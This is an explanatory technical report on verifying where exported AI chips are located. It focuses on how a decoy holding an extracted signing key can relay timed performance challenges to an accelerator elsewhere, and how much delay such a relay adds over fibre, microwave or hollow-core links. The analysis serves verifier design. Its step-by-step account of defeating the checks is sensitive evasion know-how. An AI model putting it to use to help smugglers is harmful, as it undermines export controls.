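# Relayed answers to AI-chip performance checks, and how far timing can expose them

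## What the check must prove and how a relay defeats it

AI accelerators are processors designed for the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. A location check lets the seller of a chip, or a government agency, test remotely whether the chip is still where its owner declared it to be. The party running the test, called the verifier, sends the chip a message over a network and times the answer. A relay is a way to cheat this test. A cheap device at the declared address forwards the message to a real accelerator elsewhere and returns the result as if it came from the missing chip.

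Interest in such checks comes mainly from concern about smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, said that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them on. By then the exporter can rely only on paperwork. Knowing which chips have moved would let officials concentrate their few investigators on suspicious buyers. It might also let a government permit sales to countries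 where it would otherwise ban them.

### What a signed ping measures

Satellite positioning signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to forge. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a demonstration in which researchers forged such signals for about $200, and favours timing instead.

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its silicon and sends the signature back. The verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, an earlier reply cannot be reused. The landmark also measures the round-trip time (RTT), the time between sending the number and receiving the signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the RTT puts an upper limit on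 how far away the signer can be.

Timing sets only a maximum on how far away the signer can be. Congestion, a roundabout route or a deliberate pause can delay a reply, which widens the area where the signer might be. A distant signer can't make its reply arrive earlier except by using a faster path than the verifier assumed. A maximum distance suits export control because the exact position often matters little. To rule out one country, a verifier needs a landmark close enough to the approved site that a quick reply could not have come from across the border.

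IAPS uses the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres apart. If a company registers a chip in Gdansk and then moves it to Kaliningrad, it can leave a simple forwarding device in Gdansk. But as long as the secret key stays inside the chip, every ping must still travel to Kaliningrad for a signature and back. The extra trip lengthens the RTT, and there is no computation to hide the delay.

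### When the key leaves the chip

The ping sets a maximum distance to whoever holds the key. That maximum applies to the chip only if the chip keeps its key secret, which IAPS acknowledges as an assumption of the whole method.

The key would be difficult to remove from the chip, according to James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute. Citing Nvidia's public documents, he said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the key is very small and is on the die, the piece of silicon itself. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, though the article concedes that this may not deter a motivated actor. IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery, and the better-funded ones seem most likely to attempt extraction. If every chip signs with its own key, they would also have to repeat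 the work for each chip they wanted to hide, unless one flaw exposed many keys at once.

Signing needs very little computing power. Once the signing key has left the registered chip, an ordinary small computer in Gdansk can use it to answer every ping promptly while the chip works in Kaliningrad. This computer is a decoy, meaning a device at the approved site that holds the registered chip's signing key but lacks the accelerator's computing power. The landmark correctly measures a short distance to the decoy, and the signature is valid. More landmarks or better clocks would locate the decoy more precisely but would not reveal that the registered chip is elsewhere.

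### The performance challenge and the relay

The natural remedy is a performance challenge, which a key alone cannot answer. The challenge is a fresh, unpredictable computation, such as a long chain of matrix multiplications generated from a random number. Only a full accelerator of the stated class should be able to finish it within the deadline, which is the longest answer time the verifier accepts. A decoy working alone would miss the deadline by a wide margin.

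In an honest exchange, the registered chip is in Gdansk, holds its own key and does its own computing:

1. The verifier sends the challenge to the chip's address in Gdansk and starts a clock.
2. The registered chip computes the answer. The time this takes is the run time.
3. The chip signs the challenge and the answer together and sends them back.
4. The verifier stops the clock, checks the signature and the answer, and accepts if the total time is within the deadline.

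In a relayed exchange, the decoy in Gdansk holds the key, and a real accelerator elsewhere, the answering accelerator, does the computing:

1. The verifier sends the challenge to the same address and starts a clock. The decoy receives it.
2. The decoy forwards the challenge to the answering accelerator over the relay link, the network path between the two.
3. The answering accelerator computes the answer. It needs no key for this.
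4. The answering accelerator returns the bare result to the decoy.
5. The decoy signs the challenge and the result with the registered chip's key and sends them to the verifier.
6. The verifier stops the clock and finds a valid signature on a correct answer.

Nothing in the content of the reply distinguishes the two exchanges. If the two accelerators are equally fast, and leaving aside the small time that signing takes, the totals are:

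honest answer time = RTT + run time

relayed answer time = RTT + run time + relay delay

Timing can therefore expose a relay only through the delay it adds. Between Gdansk and Kaliningrad, that delay could be as little as about a millisecond, while the run time may be far longer and may vary from one trial to the next. If the deadline is too loose, the verifier accepts the relayed answer (a missed relay), and if it is too strict, an honest chip on a slow network fails (a false alarm).

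The link is also not hard to get. IAPS estimated that leasing a dedicated strand of fibre between the two cities would cost very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and noted that many of the likely adversaries probably have such fibre already. IAPS was considering a different attack, making ping times look shorter, but the same strand would also work as a relay link.

### Three claims that one answer can seem to prove

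Proving that the chip is in place requires proving three separate claims. If the answer could have been relayed, its acceptance proves only one of them.

| Claim | Evidence for it in an accepted answer | Under a relay |
|---|---|---|
| The registered chip's key is here | A valid signature on a prompt reply to a ping | True: the decoy holds the key |
| An accelerator of this class is here | A correct answer to the challenge within the deadline | False: the answer came over the relay link |
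| The registered accelerator is here | None directly; the verifier infers it from the other evidence | False: the registered chip is elsewhere |

The prompt ping shows that a key is at the site, and the correct answer shows that some accelerator could be reached before the deadline. Neither shows that the key and the accelerator are in the same piece of hardware, or even the same building. The verifier infers that they are in the same hardware, which is true in an honest exchange but depends on the key never having left its chip. A decoy is possible only when a key has left its chip, so the inference fails in exactly the cases the challenge was added to detect.

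For export control, the check must prove that the registered accelerator itself is at the site. Proving that the site has an accelerator of the right class would not be enough, because an owner with several such chips could send one abroad and use another to answer the check.

### A moved chip or a substitute

Who does the computing in a relay? There are two possibilities, and they give the verifier very different chances.

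The accelerator that answers the check may be the registered chip itself, moved to another site. The relay link then has to reach that site, so the delay grows with the distance the chip has moved. The owner also has to keep the chip online and interrupt its work whenever a challenge arrives.

The answering accelerator may instead be a substitute, another chip of the same class. The registered chip then plays no part in the exchange and can be anywhere, switched off or disconnected from the internet. The cheater could choose a substitute a few streets from the approved site, in a data centre that holds such chips legally, and the relay delay would be too small for any workable deadline to expose. Even if the substitute were in the approved building, making the claim about the class of accelerator true, the claim about the registered chip would still be false.

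To use a substitute, the cheater needs a second genuine accelerator that is free whenever a challenge might come, although one substitute could perhaps serve several decoys in turn. IAPS argues that a central registry of chips would make faking locations harder, since adversaries would need chips registered close to where they really operate. A registry alone does not stop a company with a large lawful fleet from using one of its chips to cover for another. However, the substitute is a different chip from the registered one, so a test of the hardware's individual characteristics might tell them apart. A registered chip that had been moved would still pass this test, because it would have computed the answer itself.

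### Location checks in law and in products

The main legislative proposal is the US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House days later. Congress had not passed it as of 4 December 2026, but it had come close. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had just given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, also said that the act's text had changed little.

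The act would prescribe a result and leave the technique largely open. An amendment text of 28 June from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the version that a House committee approved in March as offering about four options, including pings and periodic on-site audits, and leaving the choice to the department. A performance challenge could presumably qualify as part of such a mechanism, but so could inspections that involve no timing.

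A failed check would not switch a chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. A late answer would more likely lead to questions or a visit. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes timing checks as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections to follow up anomalies.

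The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical talks that of course they could do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

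Nvidia now has a product that reports a chip's location, called Fleet Intelligence. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, drawing on a Reuters report, says the software measures the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers and infers the chip's country from that delay.

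The product also checks a chip's identity and integrity. According to Nvidia's technical description, a program on the host machine collects measurements from the chip, signed with certificates on the device, and an Nvidia service compares them with expected values daily or on demand. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The description includes no timed performance challenge. As described, the product combines signatures with network delay, and its assurance about location depends on the keys staying in their chips.

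The relay described above is inferred from the design of a performance challenge, not from a recorded incident. The public demonstration on H100 chips that Transformer mentions involved signed replies to landmarks, so it doesn't show how well a relay would work against a performance challenge. IAPS's table of attacks on timing checks lists four attacks (longer delays, shorter delays, delays that differ between landmarks, and the takeover of landmarks), none of which involves a key outside its chip. A designer therefore has to estimate a relay's chance of success from network delays and run times.

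## Working out the delay a relay adds

To find out how long the relay delay is, a designer can write out the honest and relayed times in more detail than before and subtract one from the other. The honest time is:

honest time = RTT(verifier, site) + run time of the registered chip

The relayed time includes a second trip, between the decoy and the answering accelerator:

relayed time = RTT(verifier, site) + RTT(decoy, answering accelerator) + run time of the answering accelerator + forwarding overhead

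The forwarding overhead is the time that the machines at the two ends of the relay link spend receiving messages and passing them on. Both exchanges include one signature, so signing cancels out. Subtracting the honest time from the relayed time leaves:

added time = RTT(decoy, answering accelerator) + forwarding overhead + difference between the two run times

The added delay does not depend on the trip between the verifier and the site. It would therefore be the same measured from a landmark in the next street or from one on another continent, although network delays would be steadier for the nearer landmark.

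The difference in run times is zero if the answering accelerator is as fast as the registered chip, and negative if it is faster. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a cheater who speeds up the computation can use the time saved to place the chip further away. For now, assume that the two chips are equally fast. The forwarding overhead is probably a small fraction of a millisecond on good equipment, and a verifier can't rely on a cheater using bad equipment, so it is safest to count the overhead as zero too. That leaves the RTT of the relay link, which has a minimum set by physics.

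### The physical floor

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in ordinary glass fibre. A relayed challenge has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of added time pays for only half that distance:

minimum added time in fibre (ms) = distance (km) ÷ 100

minimum added time in a vacuum (ms) = distance (km) ÷ 150

The designer reverses the ping check's conversion, starting from a distance and working out the shortest possible time. Sources round the speed in fibre slightly differently. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of internet resilience, uses 204,000 kilometres per second, so a millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 102 kilometres. TeleGeography's *It's Time To Learn About Latency* gives a rule of thumb of 10 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres. The 2% difference matters much less than the uncertainty about a cable's route.

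| Relay link | Distance | Floor in fibre | Floor in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two sites in one region | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 0.33 ms |
| Gdansk to Kaliningrad | about 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |
| Singapore to Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

These delays are small compared with the time some proposed computations take. Tee and Happel's test ran for about 2.9 seconds on Nvidia H200 chips. A relay from Kaliningrad would add about 0.03% to that time, and a relay from Shenzhen would add about 0.9%.

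The verifier does not know the distance in advance, because the cheater chooses where to put the answering accelerator. The designer can instead pick the nearest place that the check is supposed to rule out and calculate the minimum delay a relay from there would add. For a site in Gdansk, this place would be Kaliningrad. An answering accelerator closer than that, such as a substitute in another Polish data centre, would add less than the calculated minimum.

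### How measured routes compare

Real routes are slower than the floor, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. Hong Kong borders Shenzhen, so the route from Hong Kong to Singapore is a fair stand-in for the longest distance in the table. In Hatsnet's *Hong Kong → Singapore RTT*, 50 pings on 16 August 2026 averaged 31.5 milliseconds, with a minimum of 29.7. The floor for the 2,577 kilometres between the cities is 25.2 milliseconds. Microsoft's *azure network latency* gives monthly medians of 36 and 38 milliseconds, depending on direction, between the company's cloud regions in the same two cities in mid-2024.

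Shorter routes stray further from the floor in proportion:

- Between Taipei and Hong Kong, Hatsnet's *Taipei, Taiwan → Hong Kong RTT* shows about 15 milliseconds against a floor of 7.9, for a distance of 810 kilometres.
- Between its Zurich and Geneva regions, which are roughly 225 kilometres apart, Microsoft's median was 7 milliseconds. The floor is a little over 2.
- Between Guangdong and Hong Kong, over about 50 kilometres of fibre, Areapac measured 2.4 milliseconds against a floor of 0.5. Areapac sells dedicated lines and this is its own figure, so it is only a rough guide.

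Excluding Microsoft's Hong Kong figures, delays on these four routes exceeded the floor by about 2 to 7 milliseconds, even though the longest route is about fifty times as long as the shortest. Much of the excess probably comes from network equipment and local detours near each end, whose delays do not grow with distance. A cheater with a better link could therefore remove most of the delay on a short route but only a modest part of it on a long one.

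Some detours are much larger. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500 or so, and the extra distance alone adds about 35 milliseconds per round trip. IAPS also gives an average RTT of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, where the floor is under 10 milliseconds. This average is slightly higher than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

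Basing a deadline on figures like these would be a mistake. If the designer measures the public route from the approved site to the forbidden area and assumes every relay will be at least as slow, the check will catch only cheaters who use that route.

### Links faster than the public internet

Designers of location checks have known about this weakness since at least 2013. IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson, who published a method that year for checking where cloud providers keep data. The method relies on the assumption that no private network "of significantly better quality than the Internet" connects the remote sites. They acknowledged that rented dark fibre might undermine this assumption. Dark fibre is cable that lies unused until a customer leases it and attaches equipment. The customer shares it with nobody, so there is no congestion, and the signal passes through few devices.

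The IAPS estimate for leasing a strand from Gdansk to Kaliningrad assumes a price of $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Its totals correspond to 78 miles (about 125 kilometres) of cable, which would add about 1.25 milliseconds, close to the 1 millisecond in the table.

On long undersea routes, a cheater could lease a single wavelength, which is one colour of light in a fibre shared with other customers, instead of a whole strand. *APG Cable Pricing* (2025), a broker's advertisement, offered a wavelength carrying 100 gigabits per second between Singapore and Japan for $15,500 a month, with an RTT under 63.3 milliseconds. Microsoft's median RTTs between Singapore and its eastern Japanese region were 72 and 73 milliseconds. The leased wavelength would save about 9 milliseconds and come within 20% of the floor for that distance, about 53 milliseconds. The broker warns that the cable has often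 been out of service, and a relay using it would miss checks during outages. One link can carry the traffic of every decoy at a site, so the cost per hidden chip falls as the number of chips grows.

A private network isn't always faster than the public internet. Microsoft's backbone had a longer delay between Hong Kong and Singapore than Hatsnet's pings recorded two years later. *Saving Private WAN* (2024) compared internet paths with the private network that links a cloud provider's data centres. In about 20% of cases the internet path was slower by 10 to 25 milliseconds, but in parts of the world it was as good or better. A cheater, though, would presumably build or lease a private link only where it was faster than the public route.

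Other kinds of link can beat ordinary fibre altogether, because the signal travels through air or empty space instead of glass.

**Microwave.** Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which is why financial traders value microwave links. *Direct Neutrino Communication Through the Earth* (2026) cites measurements of the links between Chicago and New York. A microwave link needs a chain of towers, each in sight of the next. It could suit a relay of 50 or 100 kilometres, where it would cut the added time by about a third. A 2,600-kilometre link that has to cross the South China Sea would be very difficult to build.

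**Hollow-core fibre** guides light through a channel of air or gas inside the glass. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) reports that it cuts delay by 31%, or 1.55 microseconds per kilometre in each direction, and that trading firms have used it since 2021 or 2022. It would reduce the delay of the relay from Kaliningrad to about 0.7 milliseconds.

In the laboratory, Hong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber*, sent signals over 11,154 kilometres of hollow-core fiber by passing them repeatedly around a loop of about 360 kilometres. Companies have so far installed small amounts over short distances, but Microsoft is now moving to large-scale production for its own data centres, according to Fiber Broadband Association's *Microsoft Scales Up Hollow Core Fiber Production* (2026). RCR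 Wireless' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken of adding 15,000 kilometres over 24 months. An outsider would probably find it hard to lease a long stretch today, but a check designed now may have to work for as long as the chips stay valuable.

**Satellite lasers.** Satellites can pass messages to one another by laser at the speed of light in a vacuum, but the message must first travel up to orbit and later back down. For satellites 550 kilometres up, a common height, the climb and descent add at least 7 milliseconds to a round trip, so fibre is much faster over 50 or 100 kilometres. From Singapore to Shenzhen, a path straight up, across and straight down would take about 26 milliseconds, which is no better than the minimum over fibre. A single satellite halfway between the cities could reduce this to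 about 20. IAPS adds that converting the signal between fibre and laser or radio also takes time, and doubts that the method is practical.

Assuming the vacuum speed seems wisest for a security calculation, at least where the owner might be a state or a large company, because no usable link can have a meaningfully shorter delay. The neutrino paper considers a beam sent straight through the Earth, a shorter path than any on the surface, but the time needed to detect enough particles could cancel the gain. The drawback of assuming the vacuum speed is that the deadline must be tight enough to expose a delay one third smaller than the fibre floor, for instance 0.67 milliseconds instead of 1 for Kaliningrad. Where leased fibre is the only plausible link, the fibre floor is a reasonable choice.

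### Can a proxy defeat delay measurement?

A proxy is any machine that passes messages on for another, so a decoy is one kind of proxy. In a proposal for putting delay-based checks into practice, IAPS states that "VPNs, proxies, and artificial delay manipulation cannot defeat the verification system." IAPS reasons that these techniques usually increase delay, which does not help a cheater appear to be in a permitted country.

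Whether the claim holds depends on where the key is. An earlier IAPS example, in which a landmark in Osaka checks a chip registered in Tokyo, shows both cases:

1. *The chip is in Tokyo.* The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China.
2. *The chip and its key are in Shanghai, and a proxy in Tokyo forwards the pings.* The proxy cannot sign, so each ping must continue to Shanghai, about 1,760 kilometres away. Even over perfectly straight fibre this adds 17.6 milliseconds to the round trip of 9.3. The landmark computes a limit of about 2,700 kilometres, which takes in Shanghai, and the chip fails to clear itself.
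3. *The chip is in Shanghai, but its key is in a decoy in Tokyo.* The decoy signs at once. The landmark measures 4.665 milliseconds and a limit of 933 kilometres, exactly as it would for an honest chip.

The claim is right about a proxy that cannot sign, but wrong about a decoy. Most AI accelerators cannot run the checking protocol alone, so an ordinary processor in the same machine runs it for them. The proposal requires security measures to stop that processor from copying the accelerator's credentials or using them remotely. The processor should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. If those measures fail, the cheater has a decoy rather than a proxy that cannot sign.

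Adding a performance challenge brings back the 17.6-millisecond delay in the third case, because the decoy must now send the challenge to Shanghai. But that delay is added to a run time that may be a hundred times longer.

The proposal also suggests secondary checks, such as traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a message passes through to reach its destination. Traceroute would show an ordinary route to the Tokyo site but not the relay link, which begins behind the decoy. Asking the site's internet provider about leased lines might reveal one, but many data centres have private lines for legitimate reasons.

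Network timing reveals little about the accelerator itself. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) located a rented Nvidia B200 accelerator using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. The closest device recorded a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of it, and all but one of 169 responses were consistent with a position within 44 kilometres of the data centre's claimed address. The rented machine did not answer pings, so the devices timed its replies on an open network port. Those replies come from the host computer's network connection and involve no work by the accelerator, so a cheap computer at the same address with the same port open could have produced the same result. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that network measurement alone is vulnerable to relays, and they combine it with a test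 of the individual chip.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the same weakness when the chip does the timing. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip security company, considers a chip that calculates its own position from how quickly well-known servers reply. The owner of a private data centre can place impostor servers beside the chip, so that it calculates it is a few milliseconds from a Google server. Best's remedy is to make the servers prove their identity. This works as long as the real servers' keys stay secret.

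### The size of the challenge

So far the relay link has needed low latency but not high bandwidth, because the messages are tiny. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The verifier sends a random number and a timestamp. The accelerator expands these into two large matrices, performs a series of multiplications and returns a hash, a short value that changes completely if any part of the result changes. The random number and the hash are commonly 32 bytes each. Even if addressing and encryption bring each message to 200 bytes, a 1-gigabit-per-second link sends it in 1.6 microseconds.

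Monfared and colleagues suggest that such a computation is difficult to outsource to ordinary processors, small accelerators or remote clouds. Ordinary processors and small accelerators lack the computing power, but a remote cloud with the same class of accelerator has enough. Its accelerator can generate the matrices from the seed as easily as the registered chip could, so the matrices never cross the network and the only obstacle is the added RTT.

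The verifier could make relaying harder by sending gigabytes of fresh random data instead of a seed. Random data cannot be compressed, so the decoy would have to forward all of it. Suppose the challenge is 10 gigabytes and the verifier's connection to the site carries 10 gigabits per second. An honest chip would wait 8 seconds for the data to arrive. A relay link of 1 gigabit per second would need 80 seconds to pass it on, so the answer would miss the deadline and expose the relay.

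With a wider relay link the advantage disappears. The decoy does not have to wait for the whole challenge before forwarding it. It can send each piece on as it arrives, and if the relay link is at least as wide as the verifier's connection, the last piece reaches the answering accelerator only one propagation delay late:

extra transfer time = (data size ÷ relay bandwidth) − (data size ÷ verifier's bandwidth), or zero if this is negative

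In this example, the 100-gigabit wavelength from Singapore to Japan would have ten times the capacity needed. Large challenges therefore rule out low-capacity links, including many radio and satellite links, but barely constrain relaying over leased fibre.

Sending 10 gigabytes to each chip burdens honest sites. A data centre with 1,000 registered chips would have to receive 10 terabytes for each round of checks. The time to move 10 gigabytes across the internet also varies by far more than the few milliseconds the verifier hopes to detect.

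A relay is easier to detect if the verifier's connection to the chip has more bandwidth than any relay link the cheater can afford. A trusted server inside the data centre might deliver data at 400 gigabits per second, so the 10 gigabytes would take 0.2 seconds. They would take 0.8 seconds over a relay link of 100 gigabits per second. The relay would then add 0.6 seconds, more than twenty times the propagation delay between Singapore and Shenzhen. The cheater could respond by leasing more wavelengths or equipping a whole strand of fibre. Hong and colleagues carried 25.6 terabits per second over 1,439 kilometres, which is fast enough to send 10 gigabytes in about 3 milliseconds. Sending more data would therefore make a relay more expensive, perhaps much more, but not impossible.

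## Choosing a challenge whose run time does not hide the relay

A relay link with enough capacity can forward even a large challenge without falling behind, so the verifier has to detect the link's delay. It can do so only if the answer time varies by less than that delay for other reasons. The quantity to work out is the slack, which is the deadline minus the fastest total time a cheater could achieve without the relay link. A relay fits if its delay is smaller than the slack. The physical floor on the delay turns slack into distance:

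hidden distance in fibre (km) = slack (ms) × 100

Each millisecond of slack allows a relay of up to 100 kilometres in fibre, or 150 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. Places on Earth are at most about 20,000 kilometres apart, so 200 milliseconds of slack allows a relay to anywhere on Earth over straight fibre, and 133 milliseconds is enough at the vacuum speed.

The formula does not include the length of the computation. A ten-second challenge with 1 millisecond of slack would expose any relay longer than 100 kilometres, while a 50-millisecond challenge with 20 milliseconds of slack would miss a relay of 2,000 kilometres. Network delays also widen the slack, but for now we can assume that the network is perfectly steady.

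Slack is the time the verifier adds to the deadline so that honest chips pass even on a slow run, plus the time a cheater saves by finishing the computation sooner than the registered chip would. Suppose that honest runs of Tee and Happel's 2.9-second challenge sometimes take 4% longer than usual and that a cheater can finish 3% sooner. The slack is then 7% of the run time, or 203 milliseconds, which is enough for the answering accelerator to be anywhere on Earth.

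Length still matters indirectly. Many causes of variation, such as a lower clock speed, stretch the whole computation in proportion, so slack tends to be a percentage of the run time. The designer can then work out the longest run time at which the check still exposes a relay from a given place:

| Slack as a share of run time | Kaliningrad to Gdansk (1 ms) | Shenzhen to Singapore (26 ms) | Opposite side of the Earth (200 ms) |
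|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 ms | 5.2 s | 40 s |
| 1% | 100 ms | 2.6 s | 20 s |
| 5% | 20 ms | 0.52 s | 4 s |
| 20% | 5 ms | 0.13 s | 1 s |

### Challenges that researchers have timed

Monfared and colleagues report the widest set of measurements. They timed four kinds of challenge on graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator. They wanted to know whether a GPU was busy, so they designed the challenges to react to other work on the chip. They mention location estimation as a possible use but did not test it. They also set no formal thresholds and measured no error rates.

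In a **proof-of-work** challenge, the chip tries random inputs to a hash function until one gives an output below a target. Every attempt has the same small chance of success, so the expected time remaining does not depend on how long the chip has already searched. Solve times therefore follow a roughly exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. On an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, 1,000 solutions took an average of 18.8 seconds each, with a median of 13.2.

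A spread this large hides the delay from any relay. To reject only 1% of honest answers, the verifier would have to allow about 87 seconds for each one. A relay from the opposite side of the Earth would raise the rejection rate from 1% to 1.01%. Averaging helps little. Monfared and colleagues suggest collecting at least 20 solutions, which still leaves a standard error of about 4.2 seconds in the average. Reducing that error to 200 milliseconds would take nearly 8,900 solutions, or about 46 hours of continuous work.

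In a sequential task, the chip squares a large number repeatedly, and each squaring needs the previous result. This is called a verifiable delay function because the chip can also produce a short proof that it did every step. The amount of work is fixed, so the times are much steadier. With about a million squarings in each of 256 parallel chains, the T4 took 5.216 seconds, with a spread of 0.018 seconds. If that spread is a standard deviation, it is about 0.35% of the run time and corresponds to 1,800 kilometres of fibre.

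On an H100, the researchers combined matrix multiplication with a lottery like the one in proof of work. The chip multiplies pairs of matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target. At the harder of two settings, this took 1.32 seconds on average, and the times again followed an exponential distribution. That spread comes from the lottery rather than the multiplication, so a verifier that wants to estimate distance should ask for a fixed number of multiplications instead.

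In a **memory residency** test, the verifier first fills much of the GPU's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment it sends fresh random numbers, and the chip must compute hashes that draw on the stored data. In a test using an H100 and 60 gigabytes of data, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds later when the data was in the host computer's memory than when it was in the GPU's own. That gap is larger than the delay of any relay over straight fibre, but it shows only which memory holds the data, not where the GPU is.

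Other work on the chip slowed all these tests. On the T4, the average proof-of-work time rose from 19.0 seconds to 51.6 when the chip was also running a 7-billion-parameter language model. The sequential task went from 5.1 seconds to 9.3 with the same model. On the H100, running a 72-billion-parameter model raised the matrix task's time from 2.3 seconds to 4.7. Monfared and colleagues were looking for this slowdown, but in a location check it is noise. A deadline that let a busy H100 pass would give an idle one about 2.4 seconds of slack, twelve times what a relay to anywhere on Earth needs.

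The chip therefore has to stop its other work before timing starts. The verifier could announce that a check is coming, wait for the chip to become idle and then send the unpredictable challenge. The announcement also gives a cheater time to prepare the accelerator that will answer, but that seems acceptable because a cheater who expects regular checks would probably keep one ready anyway.

The steadiest published timing comes from an older paper on a different problem. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to prove that a GPU is running unmodified code. An Nvidia A100 computes a checksum over its own program, and a trusted program on the same machine times the computation. Any tampering should either change the checksum or slow the computation down.

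The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds, or about 0.18%. The researchers set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They expected false alarms in about 0.5% of runs, and the verifier would then start again. Adding one no-op instruction to the program's main loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest of those runs missed the deadline. In a location check, the same deadline would hide a relay of about 230 kilometres, as long as the answering accelerator was no faster than the registered chip.

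This precision depended on a program that kept the whole GPU busy and on a link between the GPU and the verifier with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. Timing might be less precise for a chip answering across a network from a working data centre.

The table compares these results with the fingerprint challenge that Tee and Happel ran 480 times on 24 H200s. They warn that an inconsistent run time would let an adversary hide a move in the noise. They don't report how much their own challenge's run time varied, so it is unknown whether the challenge could meet a 7% limit or a tighter one.

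| Challenge | Hardware | Run time | Spread | Distance equal to the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | T4 | 18.8 s on average | about 18.8 s | anywhere on Earth |
| Sequential squaring | T4 | 5.216 s | 0.018 s | 1,800 km |
| Matrix lottery | H100 | 1.32 s on average | about 1.3 s | anywhere on Earth |
| Memory residency | H100 | roughly 0.2 to 1 s | not stated | unknown |
| Fingerprint | H200 | about 2.9 s | not reported | unknown |
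| Timed checksum | A100 | 0.4941 s | 0.0009 s | 90 km |

Checking the answer should not add to any of these times. The matrices in the H100 test had 32,768 rows and columns, so one product has about a billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take 3.4 seconds. It is better for the chip to return a short hash before the deadline and send the full matrix after the clock has stopped.

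The verifier can then check the product by multiplying the matrices by random vectors, without repeating the whole multiplication. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds of this check, which give a wrong product at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Ivanov and colleagues had no comparable shortcut, so their verifier recomputed the checksum on an ordinary processor, which took 21.6 seconds on the faster of two machines.

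### Which helpers the tests resist

Both research groups discuss what happens when another machine does the work. Monfared and colleagues rate outsourcing difficulty as high for proof of work and the memory test, and as medium for the other two. Elsewhere in the paper, they rate the matrix test's resistance as very high and state that the test "naturally enforces device-local execution".

Their reasons concern weaker or differently built machines. Hashing that needs a lot of fast memory is inefficient on custom chips, and groups of ordinary processors handle the many parallel chains of the sequential task badly. Neither obstacle slows a remote accelerator of the same class. The paper's description of a way to recognise a GPU's model states that outsourcing to identical GPUs remains possible and is "acceptable under our threat model". That is reasonable for checking whether a certain amount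 of computing took place, but a verifier checking location is worried about precisely this case, in which an identical GPU answers from elsewhere.

The memory test does make relaying more expensive in one respect. If every registered chip has its own 60 gigabytes of random data, an answering accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only one set. It could not answer for several decoys in turn, because reading another set from the host's memory would take those 350 milliseconds.

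The answering accelerator can still be far away, though, because the data arrives before the timed part begins. The decoy can forward it over a slow link, and the accelerator then starts the test with the data loaded, as an honest chip would. An honest owner would also be reluctant to give up three quarters of a chip's memory permanently. Loading the data before each check avoids this, but 60 gigabytes takes 48 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

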